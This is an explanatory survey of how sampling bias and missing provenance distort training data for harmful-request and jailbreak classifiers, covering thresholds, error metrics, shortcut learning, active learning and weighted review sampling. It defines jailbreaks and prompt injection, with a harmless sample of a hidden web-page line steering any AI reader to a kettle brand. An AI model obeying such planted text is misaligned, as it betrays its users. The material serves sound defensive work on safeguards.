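# Sampling bias and data provenance in training data for harmful-content and jailbreak classifiers

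## What harmful-request and jailbreak classifiers learn from their data

Companies that run language models often use a second model to catch unwanted requests and answers. This model is a classifier, which labels each request or answer as harmful or harmless. Researchers also call it a guard model, a guardrail or a safeguard.

Developers train a harmful-request or jailbreak classifier on texts they have collected and labelled, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the harmful texts from the harmless ones. What it detects therefore depends heavily on which texts were collected. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between those texts and live traffic (the requests the deployed classifier receives), caused by how developers selected the texts. Provenance is the record of where each text came from, who or what wrote it, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. Without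 that record, sampling bias is hard to find and even harder to correct.

### What the classifiers read

*SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts classifiers by when they act. Some read the request before the main model does. This saves computation because the main model doesn't answer blocked requests, but the classifier can judge only the request. Others read the finished answer, so they can catch harmful text however the user obtained it, but they add a delay. A further group reads the main model's internal activations while it works, which requires access to them. Some classifiers also score an answer while the main model is still writing it. *AERIC* (2026), a study of early warning in harmful dialogue, tested one of these, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reads each new piece of the answer as it appears.

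Whether a classifier judges requests or answers determines what its training examples look like. A request classifier needs labelled requests, while an answer classifier needs answers with their own labels, usually together with the requests that prompted them. The two labels can differ. If someone asks how to forge a prescription and the model declines, the request is harmful but the answer is harmless. A developer who copies the request's label onto the answer teaches the classifier that refusals are harmful. It is also easy to label a harmful answer as harmless because, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out, a polite answer without profanity can still contain detailed instructions for a crime. Requests and answers are also mostly tested on different datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for both, used five datasets for requests and four for answers, with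 only one in common.

Most classifiers return a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an open attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, and OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds for flagging content.

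Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a request classifier that blocks at 0.25 by default. At 0.03 it blocks more requests and may raise more false alarms, and at 0.50 it may miss more harmful ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a system for Bangla that can also send requests for review. It refuses requests with a harm score of at least 0.43, sends others for review if the classifier is sufficiently unsure of their label, and lets the rest through. Operators who want to catch more harmful requests can use a second setting that lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35. The developers chose the main thresholds using 348 labelled examples, so an unrepresentative sample can distort a classifier's results both in training and when someone sets the threshold.

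A filter can make a model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's harmful-content classifier, cut the main model's violations concerning child sexual exploitation by 47% to 59%, depending on where the filter was placed, but increased refusals of harmless requests by 25% to 102%.

### Harmful request, jailbreak and prompt injection

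A harmful request asks for content that the policy in force forbids, however the user words it. A jailbreak is wording added to a request to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in data that a model processes, meant to override what its user or operator asked for. Any of these can occur without the others:

| Example | Harmful request | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
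|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks outright how to forge a prescription | Yes | No | No |
| A user invents an elaborate role-play to get a birthday poem out of an assistant restricted to recipes | No | Yes | No |
| A web page contains a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to recommend one brand of kettle | No | No | Yes |

The kettle line is an injection because of where it appears. If the user typed it into the chat, it would be an ordinary instruction. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats injection more as confusion over where instructions begin and end than as harmful text. The model card for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the first version of the company's attack detector, recommended screening users' messages only for jailbreaks and third-party documents for both jailbreaks and injections, since nobody expects a document to address a model.

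Developers do not use these labels consistently. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines "malicious" as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. This second version also drops the first version's separate injection label, which Meta had found too broad to be useful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses "malicious" for harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden information. A row labelled "malicious" in one collection may therefore count as harmless in another.

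In Fomin's comparison of existing classifiers, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks and 27.4% of the injections hidden in outside data. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 36.7% of the harmful requests. Under Meta's own definition, a bare harmful request is not malicious, so Prompt Guard 2's flags on those requests are arguably errors. One possible cause is that harmful topics and override wording often appeared together in the training data, though Fomin did not test this.

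### Measuring the errors

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a classifier on 1,000 labelled requests, 100 of them harmful, and sorts the results by score.

| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 or above | 60 | 9 |
| 0.5 to below 0.9 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.1 to below 0.5 | 15 | 135 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 80 harmful requests and 45 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, and increases precision to 87%.

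Papers on jailbreaks often report the share of attacks missed rather than recall. *SoK* uses a "pass guardrail rate", which is 100% minus recall on attacks, and distinguishes it from the attack success rate, which counts an attack only if it also gets a harmful answer out of the main model.

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If requests in the same row are treated as tied, the harmful request scores higher in the equivalent of 84,802.5 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.94. A classifier that scored at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

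A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when its false positive rate is kept low. On a private test set, Meta measured an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 21.2% of attacks. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false positive rate. AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would block a large part of ordinary use. A result like the first can occur when just over 1% of harmless texts score above most of the attacks. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper that presents version 2, reports recall at a 1% false positive rate for this reason.

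The false positive rate, recall and AUC do not depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests, but precision does and can fall sharply when harmful requests are rare.

### From live traffic to a training set

Training data for these classifiers usually comes from a few kinds of source. Chat logs contain real requests, but only from people who used that service. Jailbreak-sharing sites contain prompts that someone thought worth posting, which probably favours striking and successful ones. Red-team exercises, in which people deliberately attack a model, produce attempts shaped by the exercise's goal and rules. For example, Mosscap, one of the datasets in Fomin's collection, consists of about 224,000 attempts to make a model reveal a password. Older moderation datasets have labels assigned under a different policy, often for a different kind of text. Synthetic text, which a language model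 wrote or rewrote, is easy to produce in any quantity but reflects that model's habits of phrasing. Meta trained both versions of Prompt Guard on a mixture of public datasets (web text, user prompts and known attacks), its own synthetic injections, and the results of red-teaming earlier versions.

None of these is a random draw from live traffic. Write x for a text and y for its label. Live traffic follows some distribution p(x, y), and the training data follow p(x, y | selected), the distribution among the texts that somebody chose to collect. Bayes' rule connects them:

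p(x, y | selected) = p(selected | x, y) × p(x, y) / p(selected)

The two distributions agree only if every text in the traffic had the same chance of selection. If the developers knew those chances, they could correct the sample by weighting each example by 1 / p(selected | x, y), but they rarely do. Weighting also cannot correct for texts that had no chance of selection, because the sample contains none of them.

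A distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it later classifies. Such shifts can take several forms.

A classifier may be used on different kinds of text from those it was trained on. For example, a developer might train it on short English chat messages and then install it in an assistant that reads long contracts in Portuguese. A correct rule for identifying harmful text would still apply to the contracts, but the classifier had no similar texts to learn it from. Meta's tests of the first Prompt Guard give a rough idea of how much such a change can matter. On new examples from the same datasets as the training data, the classifier caught 99.9% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. On a separate English dataset, it caught 97.5% and flagged 3.9%. On a version of that dataset with attacks machine-translated into eight other languages,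 it caught 91.5% and flagged 5.3%. On the English set, recall fell only slightly while false alarms rose about tenfold, so the harmless training examples may have been less representative than the harmful ones. For version 2, Meta added a training penalty meant to stop the model from overfitting to its harmless examples.

Prevalence, the share of requests that are harmful, can change even when the harmful and harmless texts stay the same. Half the requests in a red-team collection may be harmful, while a homework assistant may receive one harmful request in several thousand.

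What counts as harmful can also change between applications. A question about the maximum dose of a strong painkiller may be routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists and forbidden in an app for children. Only the label differs, so someone has to relabel the text; collecting more under the old policy does not help. Meta lists new attack variants, differing shares of malicious prompts, and verdicts that depend on the application as complications in evaluating such classifiers, and warns that its published figures will not exactly match any particular application's traffic.

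### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text harmful or harmless. For example, a toy corpus might contain 1,000 harmful forum posts and 1,000 harmless office emails. Each half is a single-class dataset, meaning that all its examples have the same label. A rule that flags texts asking for something forbidden fits this corpus perfectly, but so does a rule that flags texts lacking a greeting and a signature.

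Nothing in the corpus favours the first rule. A simple classifier, such as the logistic regression in *Reflex-Guard*, turns a text into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels, and any number that correlates with the label can receive a weight, whatever the reason for the correlation. The signature rule may well be easier to learn, since email formatting looks much the same everywhere while forbidden requests cover many subjects. Testing on a held-out tenth of the corpus does not reveal the problem, because both rules get all of those examples right too.

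The rule's errors do appear in live traffic. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 800 are written like forum posts, 20 of them harmful, and 200 are written like emails, 10 of them harmful. The signature rule flags all 800 forum-style requests. It catches 20 of the 30 harmful requests, a recall of 67%, and blocks 780 of the 970 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 80%. Its precision is 2.5%. The errors are all harmless forum posts or harmful emails, the two groups that had no chance of selection in the formula above.

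Real collections resemble the toy example. Fomin assembled about 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets and, after merging two of them, counted six entirely malicious datasets and five entirely benign ones. The benign ones included 10,000 messages from the Enron email corpus. A classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from, and Fomin found that many of the trained classifiers' most important features were shortcuts of this sort.

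A classifier can also learn a shortcut from the vocabulary of a single source. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) discusses harmless questions that detectors tend to flag for containing words associated with crime or violence. One is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" Another comes from a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. These questions are hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. If a collection's harmless examples are all recipes and programming questions, a classifier can separate the classes by the word "criminal" as well as it can by a missing signature in the toy corpus.

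## Choosing which requests to collect and label

The simplest way to get training data that resemble live traffic is to draw requests at random from the logs and have people label them. Few developers rely on this alone, because harmful requests are rare and most of the labelling budget would go on harmless ones. Most also search by keyword, use an existing classifier to select candidates, collect user reports or pay people to write attacks. These methods find harmful examples faster than random sampling, but each misses particular kinds of request.

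### Random draws from logs

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 590,000 prompts to find 100 hateful threats. A random draw gives every logged request the same chance of selection, but a sample small enough to label may contain no examples of the rarest harms. It will contain many ordinary harmless requests and few hard negatives.

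A random draw also represents only the service that produced the logs. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang et al., 2023) sampled requests sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The dataset includes only the first message of each conversation and excludes non-English messages and those shorter than three words. Of its 10,166 requests, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. In OpenAI's random samples, 3.4% of texts broke at least one rule, though the two teams used different definitions.

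Lin and colleagues then tested whether older datasets could replace chat logs. They trained the same small language model on each of six existing toxicity datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat, and tested every version on human-labelled requests from the other half. The version trained on film reviews caught nothing. These are the averages for the others over five runs:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught |
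|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech annotations from Twitter | 22.6% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Jigsaw (toxic online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (exchanges with older chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

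Social media users mostly post opinions, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which probably helps explain why the Twitter and Jigsaw versions missed more than 80% of the toxic requests. However, part of ToxicChat's advantage comes from its training and test halves sharing the same demo, two-week period and four annotators. Its recall would probably fall on another service's traffic too.

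Researchers inside AI companies have since used commercial traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presents Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, measured unnecessary refusals on 5,000 conversations randomly sampled from Claude.ai Free and Pro users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This figure excludes customers who use the model in other ways, such as companies that build it into their own products.

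Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Over December 2025 it flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of requests, but recall can't be calculated from it. The team also set one of its earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same classifier refused 0.038%. The production rate was lower here, but it could have been higher. Cunningham and colleagues, who trained their classifiers on synthetic data, suggest that training data more representative of production traffic could improve them.

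Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's chat logs and may have to ask users for them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations donated by users in four countries. It scores the model's answers rather than a classifier, and finds no decline in risk across model versions. Donation doesn't require the company's cooperation, but people may withhold the conversations that would be most useful for training a harmful-content classifier.

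### Keyword search

Searching logs for words like "poison" or "explosive" finds harmful examples quickly, but it misses harmful requests that avoid those words and nearly all harmless requests on other subjects. If the search terms appear mainly in harmful requests, the search can also return too few harmless requests on the same subject.

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six datasets of social media posts labeled for abuse. Three began as random samples, to which their makers added posts likely to be abusive, such as those from users blocked for personal attacks. The makers of the other three collected posts using topics or search terms that tend to accompany abuse. One of these three, the Waseem dataset, contains 16,165 tweets, 35.3% of them abusive. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets were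 abusive.

Wiegand and colleagues trained and tested the same simple classifier on each dataset. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 80.5 on the Waseem data, against 71.8 and 70.4 on the other two topic-based sets. The high score was surprising because only 44.4% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem data contained a word from a list of abusive terms, and abuse without such words should be harder to detect. The classifier did well because the searches used to collect the data had returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse.

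To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers drew 500 new tweets at random from those containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so no more than about 7% of its flags were correct. In a second experiment, removing 25 topic words from the Waseem data lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The 25 words came from the 100 most strongly associated with abuse, an arbitrary cut-off, so the remaining score may still partly depend on topic. Authorship was also skewed, with 99% of the racist tweets coming from one account.

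Comparing scores across the six datasets gives weaker evidence, because the datasets also differ in platform, size and annotators. The football experiment avoids this problem by testing one classifier on new text from the same platform.

Between 33% and 51% of the abusive posts in the three topic-based datasets contained a listed abusive word, compared with 65% to 77% in the enriched random samples. The topic searches had therefore found proportionally more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes and sarcasm, but it was concentrated in a few subjects. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder later argued in *Implicitly abusive language* (2021) that the design of existing datasets makes implicit abuse difficult to learn.

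The 2019 paper suggests randomly sampling more posts that contain the suspicious words, since most of them will be harmless. For a chat classifier, this would mean collecting ordinary requests that contain "poison", such as a question about which houseplants are dangerous to cats. This method helps only with words that the developer has identified, and it does not find harmful requests that the original search missed.

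### Existing classifiers and active learning

A developer who already has a classifier can send annotators the requests that the classifier scores highest. This produces many harmful examples, as well as false alarms, which make good hard negatives. But the sample misses harmful requests that the classifier scores low and the ordinary harmless requests that make up most of the traffic.

Lin and colleagues used a classifier to discard requests that probably did not need human attention. They ran the first 7,599 requests through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and labelled those scoring below about 0.037 as non-toxic. This removed 4,668 requests, or 61%. In a trial with human labels, the rule had missed only one of 48 toxic requests. With so few toxic examples, though, the true miss rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

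The very low cut-off mattered because Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, caught only 2.7% of the toxic requests in ToxicChat and 1.2% of the jailbreaks. Had Lin and colleagues treated everything below 0.7 as harmless, the dataset would have lost nearly all its harmful examples. Even with the cut-off at 0.037, any toxic request that scored below it entered the dataset as non-toxic without anyone reading it.

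In active learning, developers repeat the selection as the classifier improves. In each round, the current model scores a large pool of unlabelled texts, a rule selects the most useful ones for annotators to label, and the developers retrain the model. Markov and colleagues combined three rules: selecting texts at random, selecting from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and selecting texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. They then oversampled smaller groups of traffic so that the most common type of text would not dominate the sample.

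They compared this procedure with purely random selection. Both arms of the experiment started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 production texts and the rule under test chose about 2,000 for labelling. Active learning found far more undesired content:

| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
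| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% |

After three rounds, the actively trained model also did better in every category on about 5,500 production examples.

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled production examples to a training set of about 159,000 public and synthetic ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm and from 0.55 to 0.84 for hateful content. The larger training set could account for some of the gain, but an earlier addition of 69,000 synthetic examples had raised the self-harm figure by only about 0.02.

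Despite these results, active learning can still miss harmful requests that the model confidently scores near zero. These requests are neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so only the random rule can find them. At the rates in the table, 2,000 random texts would contain on average fewer than two examples of self-harm and fewer than one hateful threat. OpenAI's checks on its annotators had the same limitation. For each category, auditors looked at ten texts labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second group could reveal harmful texts that annotators had overlooked, but only if the model had scored them above 50%.

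### User reports and red-team writing

User reports supply cases without relying on a classifier to find them. On a platform with an audience, reports favour content that many people see and dislike. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that users do not report harmful content they were looking for, and that rare harms attract too few reports for reliable monitoring. At Pinterest, where they work, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

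The problem is probably worse for chatbots. Someone who asks for instructions to commit a crime and gets them has no reason to report the exchange, and usually nobody else sees it. Users are more likely to report offensive answers or unjustified refusals. Their reports may therefore be a reasonable source of examples of false alarms, but they leave out most successful harmful requests and the many harmless ones that were answered without problems.

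Red-teamers can write attacks that have not yet appeared in the logs, though often on a narrow range of subjects. They made about 198,000 attempts against the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, all aimed at eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such exercises miss plainly worded requests from people who know no jailbreak techniques, and they supply almost no natural harmless requests.

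Newly written prompts can expose weaknesses in older collections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. Every classifier did worse on the new ones. The paper attributes the gap to the wording, since the public prompts were openly harmful and the new ones relied more on context. Some of the public prompts may also have been in the classifiers' training data. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 145 new prompts, all from one team, and neither set measures how often such requests occur in live traffic.

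### Selective labelling

In selective labelling, whether an example gets a label depends on an earlier judgement about it. If reviewers read only flagged requests, harmful requests that were not flagged never enter the labelled data. The next classifier cannot learn from them, and the problem will not show up in a test set built from the same reviews. Assuming that all unflagged requests are harmless makes the problem worse, because the missed requests then become training examples with the wrong label.

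Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation decisions, so researchers can measure the gap between precision and recall on live traffic. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 posts that the service had marked as harmful in 2025 and 1,000 drawn at random from all posts. They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the marked posts. They judged 27 of the random posts harmful, and the service had marked only six of those, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 42%, but even the upper end is far below the 83.7% precision.

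Of the 27 harmful posts, ten belonged to categories that Bluesky mostly labels automatically, such as pornography and graphic images, and six of these had labels. The other 17 belonged to categories that moderators mostly label by hand, including threats and intolerance, and none had a label. Moderators usually see only posts that someone reports or a system flags. A classifier trained on Bluesky's labels would have reasonable examples of pornography but a very incomplete set of threats. The percentages do not apply to chatbot requests, because these are social media posts, many with images. But a chat service that reviews only flagged requests would create the same gap in its data.

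Singh and colleagues also looked directly for harmful posts that the automatic system had missed. For each of 336 marked posts from the automatic categories, they found the most similar unmarked post. A copy of Bluesky's automatic system flagged 47 of these unmarked posts. Annotators read the remaining 289 and judged 36 harmful. In 22 of the 36 cases, the image classifier's score was below the threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules don't use. Reviewing posts that scored just below the threshold would have found the 22 but not the 14.

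*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) samples Bluesky posts in several ways to build a test set. The set includes 1,000 posts drawn uniformly, a group that the service had marked as harmful, 1,000 unmarked posts that closely resemble the marked ones, and 1,000 posts from verified organisations, where harmful content should be rare. The unmarked look-alikes can reveal harmful posts that the service missed, but only ones similar to those it already catches. The organisations' posts help count false alarms, though they are probably easier to recognise as harmless than a private person's joke about murder.

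The choice of harmless examples can considerably change a classifier's measured rate of false blocking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which studies classifiers that read a model's internal activations, found that a low rate on one benchmark did not stay low for harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The paper adds that its test sets do not estimate error rates on natural traffic. Any test set assembled to be difficult can provide such an estimate only if its makers know how often each kind of request occurs in that traffic.

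### Precision and misses at low prevalence

Prevalence can have a large effect on precision. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

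Precision is 4,500 / 14,450, or 31%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 99%.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, reports a two-stage classifier with a precision of 98.4%, a recall of 94.4% and a false positive rate of 14.8% on a test set of 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. Precision was this high mainly because harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones by almost ten to one. If only 0.5% of requests were harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 3%. The actual figure would probably be higher, because all 210 harmless requests imitated jailbreaks and ordinary requests should cause fewer false alarms.

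Prevalence affects scores as well. Suppose half of a training set is harmful and the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. If the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise representative, the odds for live traffic are:

odds in live traffic = odds in training data × (live prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the odds become 9 × 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.045, so the probability of harm is 4.3% rather than 90%. The formula corrects only for the change in prevalence, not for other sampling bias, such as collecting all the harmful texts from one forum.

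In practice, the operator does not know the 500 in the "not flagged" column. Reviewing every flagged request would reveal the 4,500 correct flags and the 9,950 false alarms, but recall also depends on the misses. Suppose reviewers read 500 unflagged requests chosen at random and find nothing harmful. The highest rate of harmful requests compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which

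(1 − p)^500 = 0.05

This gives p = 0.60%. At that rate, the 985,550 unflagged requests could include about 5,900 misses, so recall could be as low as 4,500 / (4,500 + 5,900), or 43%.

Finding no harmful requests in a sample of this size is weak evidence of high recall because the same result is likely even when recall is much lower. With 500 misses in the traffic (90% recall), reviewers would find none 78% of the time. With 1,500 misses (75% recall), they would still find none 47% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, they would need to review about 2,600 requests and find none harmful. But at the true recall of 90%, a sample that large would contain at least one harmful request about three times in four.

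### Sampling by score and weighting the results

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of labels if they read more of the requests that the classifier is likely to have missed. One way is to group unflagged requests into strata by score and sample some strata more heavily than others. Because the developer sets the chances of selection, the weights that correct for the uneven sampling are known, which is rarely true of other collections.

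Write πᵢ for the probability of selecting request i, and let yᵢ be 1 if a reviewer finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of harmful requests is the sum over the sample:

estimated harmful requests = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

A sampled request that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 requests when estimating the number of harmful requests. The estimate is right on average because each harmful request enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so its expected contribution is πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1. Recall cannot be estimated from flagged requests alone, because harmful requests that were not flagged had no chance of selection.

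The price is that large weights can make the estimate unstable. If stratum h contains N_h requests, a share p_h of them harmful, and reviewers read n_h of them, the variance of the estimated total is approximately

Σ N_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

Suppose 25,550 of the unflagged requests in the example score just below the threshold and contain 400 of the 500 misses. The other 960,000 contain the remaining 100. Reviewers have time for 5,000 requests and could divide them in several ways:

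| Reviews just below threshold | Reviews of the rest | Harmful requests found, on average | Standard error of the estimated misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 130 | 4,870 | 2.5 | 310 |
| 1,250 | 3,750 | 20 | 180 |
| 4,500 | 500 | 70 | 440 |

The top row follows the proportions in the traffic. Moving about a thousand reviews towards the threshold finds eight times as many harmful requests and cuts the standard error by about 40%. Moving most of the remaining reviews there, as in the bottom row, finds still more, so it would be the best choice for collecting training examples. It would be the worst for measuring recall, because each request from the large stratum now counts as 1,920, which makes the estimate less reliable than in the top row. In about 95% of such samples, none of the 500 requests from that stratum is harmful, and the estimate is near 400. In most of the others, a single harmful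 request raises it by 1,920.

Dobi and colleagues use continuous weights instead of strata to measure how often Pinterest users see content that breaks a policy. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent ν determines how strongly the sample favours widely seen items, and γ how strongly it favours those that existing classifiers score as risky. The small constant ε keeps the probability above zero for every item. If each request to a chatbot counts once, the views term drops out and, with pᵢ as the chance of picking request i on a single draw, their estimator of prevalence becomes

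estimated prevalence = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

In a year of daily use across three policy areas, sampling by score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. A simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, varied γ, which sets how strongly the score affects sampling. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

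Dobi and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size, (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ is the weight of item i in the estimate. It equals the number of reviews when all weights are the same and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the bottom row of the table above, the 5,000 reviews have an effective sample size of only about 530. The measure does not account for how many violations the sample contains. The middle row has a lower effective sample size than the top row, at about 3,900, but gives the better estimate. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found.

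A poor classifier does not bias the estimate, because its scores affect only which items reviewers read. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the bias stayed below 0.3%, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. Harmful requests with low scores, like the 14 Bluesky posts in categories that the rules ignored, can still be selected, but the sample may contain so few that the estimate depends on one or two of them.

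Mistakes by the labeller, on the other hand, do cause bias. If the labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, and true prevalence is θ, the expected measured prevalence is

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When harmful requests are rare, the second term can dominate. If a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% read all the unflagged requests in the example, it would wrongly mark about 985 harmless requests as harmful, almost twice the number of harmful requests among them. Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected estimate, (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f), but this requires good estimates of both error rates. Dobi and colleagues use a language model as the labeller and estimate its error rates by sending a random part of each sample to human reviewers. They also store the sampling weight of every selected item, which is needed to recompute the estimate later.

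## Recording where each example came from

If developers don't record who wrote a text, which policy the labeller applied or whether the text is a translation, they usually cannot work it out later, as with sampling weights. They therefore need to start a provenance record when they collect each example and add to it whenever someone labels or changes the text.

### A record for each example

The table shows a record for an invented harmless example: "How do I kill the weeds in my patio without hurting the dog?" In this scenario, a fictional language model called ExampleLM produced the example by shortening a forum post.

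| Field | Entry | What the developer can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Patio thread on a public gardening forum, with an archived copy | Whether the classifier works on a source left out of its training data |
| Selection | Keyword search for "kill", then a random 1 in 20 of the results | What weight the example needs in estimates |
| Dates | Posted 14 May 2025, collected 3 February 2026, rewritten 10 February 2026 | Whether a classifier trained on older examples works on newer ones |
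| Language | English, not a translation | Error rates in each language |
| Author | Forum member, then ExampleLM 2.1 | Whether the classifier treats human and machine writing differently |
| Generating prompt | "Shorten this post to one question. Keep the meaning." | Which other examples to inspect if the prompt turns out to be faulty |
| Labellers and policy | Annotators 12 and 31, both "harmless", under policy version 3.2 | Which labels to review after a policy change |
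| Edits | Took out the username and town before rewriting | Whether cleaning altered one class more than the other |
| Parent example | No. 4181, the full forum post | Whether versions of one text are in both training and test data |
| Licence and consent | Forum terms allow research use; nobody asked the author | Whether the developer may publish the text |

Source and author need separate fields because people post machine-written text on forums. If the author is unknown, the field should be marked as unknown. The parent field links a translation or rewrite to the record of the example it came from, so a developer can trace it back to the original. If a forum member asks for a post to be removed, the developer can also find every example derived from it.

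A useful first check is how well each field predicts the label on its own. If language models wrote 900 of 1,000 harmful examples and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, calling every machine-written text harmful would be right 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't see the author field, but it may be able to recognise machine writing from its style.

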